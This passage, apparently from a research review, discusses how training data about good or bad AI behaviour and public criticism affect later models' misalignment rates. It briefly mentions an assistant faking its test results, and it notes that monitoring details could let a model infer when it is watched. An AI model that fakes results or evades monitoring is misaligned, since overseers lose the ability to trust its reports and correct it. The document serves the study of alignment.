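After fine-tuning and DPO, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about good behaviour did so 9 per cent of the time, and the model trained on documents about bad behaviour also did so less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress, which resembles Maini and colleagues' argument about harmful web pages. But documents about bad behaviour caused lasting harm when the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining. With one run per version, it is hard to say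 how much weight either result deserves.

In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the timing of good examples mattered less than the timing of reflections. Adding good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training gave a rate of 15.2 per cent after fine-tuning without the instruction, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were present throughout. Adding them late may have been enough because the documents closely resembled the test questions. Fiction about kind AI companions worked much less well in these experiments, although Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI seemed to help in *Teaching Claude Why*. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on harmful data.

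### Public criticism of AI systems

News reports, safety research and complaints about AI misconduct can end up in the training data of later models. Soon after Hu and colleagues published their results, a forum post titled *consider keeping your threat models private* warned that describing how AI might go wrong could make those failures more likely.

The evidence so far gives this worry limited support. Hu and colleagues used a concentrated set of about 150 million tokens, repeated three times. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of misbehaviour in pretraining, which raised the rate of bad choices by 6 points on matching questions but not on others. A single critical report would be a tiny fraction of either amount. The gains from filtering suggest that the total volume of writing about AI could still matter, but a few writers keeping quiet would hardly change that volume.

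There is no good evidence that condemning the misconduct protects later models either. Public criticism is usually in the third person, and third-person comments had almost no effect on Minder and colleagues' small model. But most of their documents were not about AI, so criticism that a model could apply to itself might have more effect.

None of these studies trains one model on accounts of real AI misconduct and another on the same accounts with criticism added. A proper test would also need to include a version of the accounts that says what the system should have done, and to hold length and later training constant. The models so far have also been small, and Minder and colleagues did not test whether their models' values would survive reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use on a large scale.

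Until someone runs that experiment, the results support including the better action in the commentary. Tice and colleagues' good examples had much larger effects than their bad ones, and in Epifano's experiments replacing bad advice helped, while deleting it hardly did. For example, an article about an assistant that faked its test results could add that the assistant should have reported the failure, and explain why.

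Technical detail is a separate risk, because a model can learn a method from an article that condemns it. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may still be worth filtering out text such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor models' reasoning, because it could help a model infer when someone is watching.
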